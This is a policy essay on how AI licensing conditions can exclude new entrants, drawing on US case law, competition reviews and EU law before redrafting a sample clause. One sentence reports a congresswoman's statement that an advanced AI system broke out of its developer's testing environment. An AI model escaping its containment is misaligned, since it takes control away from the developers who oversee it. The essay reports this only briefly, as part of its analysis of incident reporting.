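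Some rules that might matter to AI companies are harder to challenge. Agencies can skip public comment on rules involving military or foreign affairs functions, and a department might claim that exception for a rule about models that can carry out cyberattacks. A court can't set aside a voluntary accord like the White House's, because it contains no binding rule.

### Licences to sell caskets

A company excluded by a state statute can argue that the statute violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection. Federal law has to meet nearly the same standard. For ordinary economic rules, judges apply rational-basis review, under which a rule needs only a plausible connection to a legitimate purpose. The challenger has to rule out every conceivable purpose, including those the legislators never considered.

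The Supreme Court's nearest precedent for a track-record requirement concerns food carts. In 1972 New Orleans banned them from the French Quarter, except for vendors who had worked there for at least eight years. Only two qualified, each with more than 20 years in the Quarter. Nancy Dukes, who had worked there for two years, sued. An appeals court agreed with her that the city had created a protected monopoly and had no reason to think that long-standing vendors would respect the Quarter's traditions any better. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1976. It held that the city could remove the newest vendors first because they had probably invested less, and because the two long-standing vendors had become part of the district's charm.

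The Supreme Court also overruled its 1957 decision striking down an Illinois law on companies that sold money orders. The law exempted American Express by name because of its size and financial standing. After the food-cart case, even a law that names an incumbent might survive if someone could think of a public reason for it.

Courts have still struck down some laws. Tennessee was one of several states that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. A licence there took two years of training, little of it about caskets. Two casket shops challenged the law, which the state defended as a way to protect public health and consumers. The Sixth Circuit struck it down in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002). Judge Danny Boggs pointed out that Tennessee let people bury a relative in a homemade casket or in none at all. Funeral directors' caskets were more expensive than the shops' but no safer.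 Boggs concluded that the legislature had extended the licence to casket sales in 1972 to protect funeral directors, and that this was not a legitimate purpose.

Oklahoma's law was nearly identical. An applicant needed 60 hours of college credit and a year's apprenticeship, including embalming 25 bodies, and less than 5 per cent of the training was relevant to selling caskets. An online casket company sued but lost in the Tenth Circuit's *Powers v. Harris* (2004). Judge Deanell Tacha wrote that the legislators' motives were irrelevant, and that protecting an in-state industry is a legitimate purpose if doing so breaks no other federal law. She warned that a rule against protectionism would threaten tax breaks and every licensed profession. Judge Timothy Tymkovich rejected this reasoning but agreed with the result, because the state had used the law against funeral directors who cheated grieving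 customers.

Louisiana's case involved 38 monks who had invested $200,000 in making wooden caskets, which they sold for $1,500 or $2,000, much less than funeral homes charged. A state board ordered them to stop. By law, eight of its nine members were funeral directors or embalmers. Two bills to change the law apparently never got out of committee. The monks won in the Fifth Circuit in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013). Judge Patrick Higginbotham accepted that a court may imagine a purpose for a law, but refused to imagine facts that the evidence had disproved.

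### Why the courts divided

The judges disagreed partly about whether a state may protect an industry for its own sake. Tacha relied on Supreme Court decisions that had upheld laws favouring one industry, such as a lower tax on riverboat slot machines than on those at racetracks. Higginbotham thought each favour in those decisions had some link to the public good, such as economic development, and that a law without such a link was just a transfer of wealth.

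They also disagreed about how closely courts should examine a legislature's choices. Boggs considered the 1972 amendment and asked why the legislature had not simply applied its consumer protection rules to casket shops. Tacha thought judges should not ask such questions, because they would "paralyze" state governments by repeatedly telling them to try again.

Most AI licence conditions would survive under either view. Courts struck down the casket laws because the states did not regulate caskets at all, so restricting who could sell them protected nobody. Legislators can plausibly believe that a developer with high revenue is better able to pay for an accident, or that one with millions of users has found more faults. A court would accept these reasons for excluding a start-up, even if they are poor ones. It might strike down a condition with no connection to safety, such as a requirement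 that AI developers also sell mobile phones.

Some state courts review such requirements more closely under their own constitutions. In 2015 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the training requirements for eyebrow threaders because they went too far beyond safety and consumer protection. The federal Constitution also limits states' power to discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Agarwal and Ellig suggested in *Buried Online* that online casket sellers could use this rule, which the Supreme Court applied to wine shipments in 2005. An AI developer could use it against a state that favoured local companies, but not against a revenue threshold that applied equally to all companies.

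### Certificates of need

A certificate-of-need law requires a company to prove that the public needs another provider before it can open a clinic or offer a medical service. Supporters say this prevents waste and gives each provider enough patients to work efficiently. In 1974 Congress made federal health funding depend on states having such laws, and within eight years every state except Louisiana had one. Congress repealed the condition in 1987 after disappointing results. By 2022, 35 states still had certificate-of-need laws of some kind.

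In March 2018, Dipendra Tiwari and Kishor Sapkota applied for a certificate to provide home healthcare to Nepali speakers in Louisville, Kentucky. Kentucky lets competitors intervene, and Baptist Health, which already offered home healthcare in the city, argued that the official formula showed too little need for a new provider. The state refused the certificate.

Kentucky required a newcomer to show that 250 more patients needed the service, but an existing provider that wanted to expand had to show only 125. If unmet need grew by 50 patients a year, it would pass 125 in the third year. An existing provider could then expand to serve those patients, and the count would start again. If that happened each time, unmet need would never reach the 250 patients a newcomer had to show.

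Judge Justin Walker refused to dismiss the entrepreneurs' suit in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), but they lost after both sides had gathered evidence, and lost again in the Sixth Circuit in *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton agreed that a law with no purpose except protecting incumbents would be unconstitutional, as his court had held in the Tennessee casket case. He also thought that certificate-of-need laws had probably failed. But he reasoned that a legislator could plausibly believe that larger providers are more efficient and that a newcomer needs 250 patients to stay in business. He concluded that legislators, not courts, should weigh those benefits against the harm to competition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Thompson Hine, *Supreme Court Denies Review of Kentucky Certificate of Need Law*, 2022).

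Under the federal AI bills, regulators would judge whether a model is safe, not whether the public needs it. A regulator could still give incumbents an opportunity to object like Baptist Health's by letting them intervene when an entrant applies for a licence. The incumbents' technical staff might spot real dangers, but the incumbents would also gain from each month of delay, and only the sham exception would limit what they could file.

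### Reviews by the government itself

A government can also look for rules that protect incumbents before anyone sues. On 9 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to send the FTC and the Justice Department lists of their regulations that restrict competition. The White House's *Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers* criticises rules that "operate to exclude new market entrants". The FTC opened a public inquiry five days later.

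In a September letter to the White House budget office, Ferguson (2025), then the FTC's chairman, recommended deleting or changing more than 125 regulations. The categories he had to examine included unnecessary barriers to entry and licensing or accreditation requirements that unduly limit competition, which could cover many AI licence conditions. But the FTC can't change other agencies' rules. By 20 October it had published the letter but not the full list, according to King & Spalding's *Antitrust Agencies Target Over 125 Federal Regulations for Potential Rollback* (2025), so outsiders could not check most of its reasoning.

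One of Ferguson's examples was a proposal to require finger-detection technology on table saws. He objected that the only holder of the patents, SawStop, had sought the rule in order to eliminate competition, and he supported the Consumer Product Safety Commission's decision to withdraw it. SawStop was the newcomer that had sued the established saw makers. Withdrawing the rule protected competition but gave up its safety benefit, and table saws cut off thousands of Americans' fingers every year. The commission could instead have tried to keep the requirement and open up the technology, since SawStop had offered in 2024 to give up a key patent if the rule took effect.

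The order applies to federal regulations, so it can't remove a criterion that Congress or a state legislature has written into law. Its definition of an agency also leaves out the Executive Office of the President, and therefore the White House offices that negotiate with AI companies.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed its *Competition Assessment Toolkit* for use both before and after a rule takes effect. Officials first go through a checklist with four main questions: whether the rule limits the number or range of suppliers, limits suppliers' ability to compete, reduces their incentive to compete, or limits customers' choices and information. If any answer is yes, officials look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose and compare the options.

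The invented licensing clause would fail the first question in three ways, because it requires a licence, excludes some types of supplier and raises the cost of entry. Officials would then have to explain why a bond or a staged release would not be enough, though the clause could still be justified. The checklist also covers self-regulation, so officials would have to examine a law that let developers write their own standards.

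Greece used the toolkit in 2013 to review rules in four sectors, including tourism and food processing. The OECD found 555 restrictions and recommended 329 changes, which it estimated would be worth about €5.2 billion a year. Greece was under unusual pressure to act because its international lenders were demanding reforms. The toolkit has no legal force, so a legislature can ignore the result.

### Proportionality in Europe

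European judges consider whether a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same purpose, which American judges refuse to do under rational-basis review. When an EU country restricts a business from another member state, it normally has to show that the restriction serves a public interest, is suitable for that purpose and goes no further than necessary.

Austria lost a case of this kind in 2009. Officials had refused to let Hartlauer, a German company, open a dental clinic in Vienna because they saw no need for another one. The Court of Justice accepted the aim of keeping the health system in balance, but ruled against Austria because group dental practices offered the same services and needed no permission. It also criticised one region for measuring need by asking dentists who would compete with the new clinic. Kentucky won a similar case, although it too exempted some providers of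 similar services and allowed competitors to take part in the process.

The protection is weaker against EU legislation. The principle of proportionality still applies, but judges usually strike down a policy choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate. A company usually can't sue directly to annul a law such as the AI Act, because it has to show the law affects it individually. But if the European Commission rejected a start-up's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the start-up could challenge that decision within about two months and argue in the same case that the threshold itself was unlawful.

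### The invented clause in court

If Congress passed the invented licensing clause described at the beginning, and the three companies that could satisfy it had lobbied for it, the fourth company could not sue them under antitrust law. A constitutional challenge to the revenue and user requirements would almost certainly fail, because a judge would need only a plausible safety reason to uphold each one.

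The company would have a better chance challenging the list of approved evaluators, because the Secretary of Commerce would choose whom to include. If the Secretary listed two evaluators and refused a third that used the same tests, a court could demand a sensible explanation. Winning would shorten the queue for certificates, but the company would still need $500 million in revenue and two years of service.

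Even a successful lawsuit might come too late. Tiwari and Sapkota applied for their certificate in 2018, and their case ended in 2022. An AI model would be out of date long before such a wait ended. A judge can suspend an agency's rule while a case continues, but usually only if the company shows early on that it is likely to win.

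## Drafting safeguards, applied to a sample clause

An excluded company usually loses in court, or wins too late to benefit, so the best time to protect it is when the rule is being drafted. The invented clause below sets no minimum revenue, unlike the licensing clause described at the beginning. It requires only experience and a certificate, which many legislators would think reasonable.

> A developer may release a covered model only if it
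> (a) has operated a model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations for at least 24 months without a reportable incident; and
> (b) holds, on the date of its application, a safety certificate from an evaluator approved by the Secretary.

A covered model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary is the Secretary of Commerce.

### Who could meet the clause today

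If the clause took effect today, 5 December 2026, no developer, not even the largest, could release another covered model. Grok 3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model above 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, so no developer has operated such a model for 24 months. The Secretary also has no list of approved evaluators, because no federal law provides for one.

xAI could complete its 24 months in February 2027 if it has kept Grok 3 in service. Cole Salvador notes in *Certified Safe* that most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't work out when xAI's rivals would qualify. Until one did, xAI could have the American market for new frontier models to itself. The clause also doesn't make clear whether a developer must operate one model for the full 24 months or may count several in succession. If only one model counts, a developer that retires each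 model after a year will never qualify.

Requiring a clean record would exclude some incumbents too. In July 2026, Rep. Erin Houchin said in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. Ziosi and co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent. The effect of such a requirement depends largely on which incidents count as reportable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists unauthorised access first among critical safety incidents. Three of its four kinds of incident require no harm to anyone, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

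Suppose a developer has a 3 per cent chance of a reportable incident in any month. Its chance of 24 clean months in a row is 0.97^24, or about 48 per cent. If each incident restarts the count, reaching 24 takes three years on average. A developer that monitors its model more closely and so finds twice as many incidents has a 23 per cent chance of 24 clean months.

Whether a newcomer can comply depends on what "operated" means. If it covers private use inside the company, a newcomer can train a model, run it in-house for two years and then apply. But few investors would pay for that, and the regulator would learn little about how the public uses the model. If "operated" means serving customers, a company with no such model on the market when the clause takes effect can never build its record in the United States.

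### Naming the risk and the result

The first step in rewriting the clause is to state the risks it should address. The drafter of condition (a) may have wanted to know that a developer can find faults that appear only in wide use, or that it can keep thieves away from its model, or just that it is a serious company. These aims need different evidence, and the last has nothing to do with safety. The new clause begins:

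> (1) The purpose of this section is to prevent the release or theft of a model that gives a person without expert training substantial help in causing mass casualties.

The 24-month record is now hard to defend, because two clean years are almost no evidence about rare disasters. A written purpose also stops an agency from looking for a reason for its rule after somebody complains, as the Forest Service did with its tank limit. The state laws on frontier models partly state their purpose by defining catastrophic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, recommended choosing every threshold to match its purpose. For example, a lawmaker might set a threshold by revenue to shield start-ups, or by test results to prevent misuse.

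Tying a regulator to a list of risks can reduce safety, because the regulator can't act on a danger nobody listed. Salvador warns of the "Lucretius problem", in which regulators assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones. The EU partly addresses this by letting a scientific panel alert the European Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk, even if the model falls below every numerical threshold. The sample clause could similarly let the Secretary add a risk to subsection (1) after publishing the reasons. But an anxious legislature might list every danger it could think of, and then almost any condition would match one of them.

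The second step is to replace the record and the certificate with the results they were meant to indicate:

> (2) Before releasing a covered model, a developer must show that skilled testers, working for a period the Secretary sets for all applicants, could neither obtain such help from the model nor steal the model.

This is a performance standard. Salvador quotes an American rule requiring airliners to give flight attendants an emergency way into the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. The manufacturer can choose a keypad, a key or something else. Under subsection (2), a start-up that lets hospitals run its model on their own machines could use whatever safeguards work there, even if it can't read users' conversations. California's SB 53 takes some of this approach by letting large developers write their own safety frameworks.

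A performance standard works only if the test is good. American regulators can limit the expected casualties from a rocket launch to 0.0001, but Salvador points out that nobody has the data to calculate such a figure for a frontier model. A model might pass because the testers missed something. The opposite error is also possible, because skilled testers with enough time might defeat every developer's safeguards. The Secretary would then have halted all new releases by choosing a long testing period, when Congress should openly decide whether to halt them.

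Small companies may also prefer following a checklist to having to prove a result. The self-driving vehicle start-up PerceptIn spent 400 days answering officials' questions because it couldn't tell what would satisfy them. The Secretary could publish one set of methods that always satisfies the requirement and leave developers free to use others.

### Accepting other evidence

Without an or-equivalent clause like the one in European procurement law, a regulator that knows only one kind of proof may refuse a company whose model is just as safe. Naming some acceptable forms of evidence helps newcomers, because an official can't then dismiss them as unusual:

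> (3) A developer may rely on a certificate from an approved evaluator, tests by a government laboratory, records of another company's operation of the same model, or other evidence that gives equivalent assurance. It must disclose every test it has commissioned on the model, including those the model failed.

Several AI laws already accept equivalent evidence. The EU AI Act lets a developer of a model with systemic risk show compliance by other adequate means if it doesn't follow the Code of Practice. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to accept audits made for similar rules where practicable, if they also meet the state's requirements. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. Bommasani and colleagues suggested excusing a developer from some mandatory incident reporting if it did enough verifiable testing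 before release and published a summary.

Letting developers choose among equivalent kinds of evidence can create a loophole. Suppose each kind has a 5 per cent chance of making an unsafe model look safe. A developer that tries five independent kinds and submits the best result then has about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^5) of making the model look safe. Subsection (3) therefore requires developers to disclose failed tests, and the Secretary should look at all the results together.

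The strongest opposition would come from people who think developers already have too much choice. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies argued that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on safety. Under an or-equivalent clause, a developer can propose evidence, but the government still decides whether to accept it. If the Secretary has few experts, however, the developer will know far more about the unusual evidence than the official judging it. A sensible rule would require the developer to prove equivalence and the Secretary to publish a reason for each refusal, so that the next start-up knows what was missing.

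The list in subsection (3) also limits how much officials can rely on a company's reputation. Salvador is concerned for newcomers, but still suggests lighter requirements for models judged less risky, partly on the basis of "firm history". An official with that discretion could again consider a company's track record, which the rewriting removed.

### When the proof is due

The sample clause requires a certificate on the date of application, so a developer must pay for an evaluation before it knows whether the rest of its application is acceptable. ICE made the same mistake with its call centre. A safety certificate has no use before release, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet. Security is different, since a thief can steal a model before its developer releases it:

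> (4) Before training begins, a developer must show that it can protect the model from theft. It must provide all other evidence before release.

Salvador's plan follows a similar order. The regulator would check security measures before authorising training, then settle the release requirements with the developer during training. The developer would run the agreed experiments afterwards. A start-up would therefore learn early what it had to prove, and could show those requirements to investors.

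Letting a developer prove safety late makes it harder to refuse a release. By then the developer may have spent $56 million on computing and have no other product, and officials may hesitate to bankrupt it. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act avoided this problem by not requiring approval. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* explains that a developer with a bad audit would have faced disclosure and penalties, but "the release ships anyway". That is easier on entrants, but it suits only dangers that penalties can adequately address after release.

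The next step deals with evidence that only real use can provide:

> (5) If only wider use can settle a remaining question, the Secretary shall permit release to a limited number of vetted users for up to six months. The Secretary shall then permit general release unless the results show a danger named in subsection (1).

In Salvador's plan, the regulator's approval would state the conditions under which a developer could deploy its model, so it could also cover a limited release. That would let a developer without a track record gain the experience it needs for wider approval, much as the Air Force let new rockets carry its least important satellites.

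Staging a release by limiting a model to 10,000 people instead of 50 million doesn't help if one terrorist among the 10,000 could cause the harm. Vetting users therefore matters more than limiting their number. A provisional permission also can't cover a model that anyone can download, so companies that give their models away would rightly object that subsection (5) does nothing for them.

An incumbent would have to go through the same stages when a new model raised new questions. If the Secretary applied those stages only to newcomers, customers would see "provisional" beside the start-up's name but not its rival's.

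### Numbers that expire

The rewritten clause no longer uses 10^26 to determine who is eligible, but it still uses the figure to determine which models are covered. A formula could adjust the figure automatically, but two sensible formulas would move it in opposite directions. Salvador cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would lower the figure, while the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, which would raise it.

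If both trends continue for four years, the threshold would have to halve six times, to about 1.6 × 10^24, to keep covering models with the same abilities. To keep covering training runs of the same cost, it would have to double twice, to 4 × 10^26. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 256. A legislature has to choose between covering the same danger and exempting the same companies, and adopting a formula would only hide that choice.

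An expiry date makes somebody reconsider the number. If the number simply vanished, however, dangerous models would go uncovered whenever officials were busy. The new clause instead narrows its own coverage:

> (6) The Secretary shall renew or change the figure of 10^26 every two years and publish the reasons. If the Secretary does neither, this section stops covering any model that is no more capable than one the public can download. A change does not apply to training that has already begun.

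The last sentence is for investors, who want to know early whether the law will cover a model. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, if at all, and want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The AI Act gives some of this flexibility because the Commission can also consider a model's test results, the size of its training data, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

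California's yearly review of SB 53 considers suggestions from interested parties, new technology and international standards, according to the Governor of California (2025). The legislature can ignore its recommendations, however, so supporters of a new number would have to campaign again each time. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, goes further, writing that laws of this kind become outdated almost immediately. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom likewise opposes writing "perfect rules and freezing them in place" and would leave more to competing verifiers.

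Regular renewal gives companies another chance to lobby at every review. The incumbents can send the same experts every two years, and a company that fears a lower threshold will argue for a higher one whatever the evidence. Others can check the published reasons. But renewal also makes it harder for developers to stay just below a threshold or reorganise to avoid it. Some observers worry about such avoidance, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

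### Evaluators, fees and deadlines

A certificate remains one of the routes to approval, so the clause has to deal with a shortage of evaluators:

> (7) If no approved evaluator agrees to test a developer's model within 30 days, the Secretary shall test it or assign an evaluator. Developers shall pay for evaluations through a common fund, in proportion to their revenue from AI.

Suppose evaluators carry out 20 evaluations a year at $2 million each, and the developers covered have combined AI revenue of $100 billion. The fund needs $40 million, or 0.04 per cent of that revenue. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay $16,000 instead of $2 million. Salvador proposes something similar, with user fees from the industry subsidising small and new companies. The FDA relies on user fees too, which paid for $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024.

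The companies that pay the most may expect something in return, and Salvador warns that user fees can lead to regulatory capture. A fund that assigns evaluators by lot would at least keep the largest payers from choosing their own. Cheap evaluations also encourage weak applications that take up evaluators' time, so the start-up should pay something. The fallback works only if the Secretary has staff who can test a frontier model. According to figures Salvador cites, only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI worked in government.

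California has done more than any other state to build a supply of evaluators. SB 813 lets universities and non-profit groups, as well as companies, apply to be evaluators and propose their own benchmarks and methods. Evaluators may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, and the bill expressly does not require developers to hire an evaluator before releasing a model, so a shortage of evaluators would not prevent releases. But an audit under a recognised standard would count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, so a developer that couldn't get one might be at a disadvantage in court.

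California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria for evaluators, and Illinois's duty to hire an auditor begins that same day. An Illinois developer that hoped to choose an auditor from California's designated organisations might find none in time.

An evaluator can finish its work quickly and the regulator can still sit on the application. The next step sets a deadline:

> (8) The Secretary shall decide within 60 days of receiving the evidence, and may extend this period once by naming what is missing. If the Secretary does not decide in time, the developer may begin a limited release under subsection (5), unless the Secretary has identified in writing a specific unresolved danger.

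A deadline can lead officials to approve a product they haven't finished reviewing, to avoid explaining the delay. When Congress reformed drug approval in 1962, it extended the FDA's deadline for refusing a drug from 60 days to 180. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues studied later deadlines and reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times, though the FDA disputed their data.

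Subsection (8) reduces this pressure by making the consequences of a late decision less serious. A late decision leads to a limited release to vetted users, whereas full approval would release the model to everyone and automatic refusal would leave the newcomer waiting. The Secretary can block even the limited release by naming a danger. That danger must be specific enough for a court to check, because an overworked office might otherwise write the same vague sentence about every model.

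### Who wrote it, and who can object

The next step tells outsiders where a criterion came from:

> (9) When proposing a criterion, the Secretary shall publish who suggested its wording. No person with a financial interest in a developer may vote on the criterion.

In the boiler case, customers couldn't tell that a competitor had helped to arrange an apparently official answer. Subsection (9) would let a start-up ask whether the company that suggested a monitoring rule already had the monitoring software. The same question applies to rules suggested by newcomers, since SawStop held patents on the device it wanted every saw to have. The information would not show that a criterion was bad, but officials could use it to decide which criteria to examine first.

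Disclosure about AI rules currently depends on habit. Dean Ball's draft statute carries his name, and Ziosi and co-authors list contributors' new employers. Ball is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped to write the Ziosi study and to lead the earlier California report, is now at Anthropic. Both finished their work on the study before they moved. Readers of the earlier report could not have known about these moves, so no list of present interests will be complete.

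Other practices make it harder to trace wording to its source. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 comments on their draft and summarised them without naming the commenters, to protect their privacy. Hashim reported that Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill among lawmakers before it leaked. The July FRONTIER Act would have created a public register of large frontier developers and made them disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, but it would not have shown who proposes the rules.

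Completely barring people with a stake in the rules would deprive the regulator of much of its expertise. SB 813, by contrast, requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Its conflict-of-interest rules apply to evaluators but not to members of these groups. Subsection (9) lets company engineers explain, suggest and criticise, but not vote. A company could still act through a trade association or a sympathetic professor. Publishing the association's members and the professor's funding would reveal some of this.

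The last step gives excluded companies a hearing:

> (10) A criterion takes effect 90 days after publication. A company that cannot meet it may object and propose another criterion. A company founded later may do so at any time. The Secretary shall adopt the proposal or show that the proposed criterion would give less assurance. In an emergency, the Secretary may apply a criterion immediately, for up to 180 days, while considering objections.

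GAO uses much the same order of proof for contracts. Subsection (10) requires more than ordinary rulemaking does, because the Secretary must compare the two criteria as well as answer comments. SB 813's version is weaker, because it directs the agency to consult start-ups "as appropriate" and doesn't require the agency to answer them.

Objections can stall an urgent rule. If 40 companies object and each answer takes one expert a week, an office with two experts needs 20 weeks to answer them all. Incumbents would also use the procedure, as Baptist Health used Kentucky's. Subsection (10) therefore lets a company object only to a criterion that it can't meet, and bars it from intervening in another company's application. The agency can use its emergency power for urgent rules, but it could abuse that power by renewing the same emergency every 180 days. Congress could prevent this by requiring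 a new danger for each renewal.

### A newcomer under the rewritten clause

Suppose a start-up passes a security inspection of the data centre it rents, trains a covered model and finishes on 1 March. An evaluator assigned from the common fund tests the model for a month. The start-up applies on 1 April, and the Secretary has until 31 May to decide. If the tests leave a question open, a six-month limited release follows, and general release begins at the end of November. The start-up would then have waited nine months. Under the original clause it would have waited at least two years, and it could have met that minimum only if private use counted.

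Nine months is still long enough for a rival to replace its best model. If the start-up's model could do nothing new, there would be nothing to learn from a limited release, and the start-up could be selling the model by June. A careless company could still fail, which is the purpose of the rule.

The rewritten clause costs more to administer than the original. People who might otherwise test models have to judge equivalence, maintain the fund, answer objections and publish reasons. A small company may also need a lawyer to follow the ten subsections. For a moderate danger, a legislature could reasonably do without advance approval and rely only on disclosure and penalties.

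### A rule that only two companies can meet

Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a hypothetical case, a new model can find usable weaknesses in encryption that hospitals and banks won't finish replacing for two years. Congress lets developers keep such a model only if their security withstands a government team's three-week attempt to steal it. Six companies ask for the test and two pass.

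The clause has a clear purpose, because a thief with the model could read protected records before their owners changed the encryption. It requires a result, so a company may use its own data centre, rent one or keep the model on machines with no outside connection. A company that fails can repair its security and try again. The rule applies as soon as a developer's tests show that a model can break the encryption, since waiting until release would leave time for the theft. The protection has no limited version, but a company that fails may remove the ability and sell the model without it.

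A company's size and experience do not count. The government team chooses the order of its tests by lot, and a common fund pays for them. The team must test each applicant within 60 days, but if it misses the deadline, the company still may not keep the model, because a single theft would be irreversible. The company can instead place the model in a government vault while it waits, and the government must compensate it for the delay.

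The two companies that passed had supplied much of the information about how thieves might attack. The government publishes that fact, and those companies have no vote on the test. One of the four that failed objects that three weeks is longer than any real intruder would have. The government has records of intrusions that lasted for months, so it keeps the three-week period and publishes its reasons.

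Two companies now hold the most valuable model in the market, and the rule has kept out four others, at least one of which is probably honest and careful. The rule excludes these four because of the danger of theft, and they can qualify by improving their security. The rule expires when the hospitals and banks have replaced their encryption, even if the two companies want to keep it.
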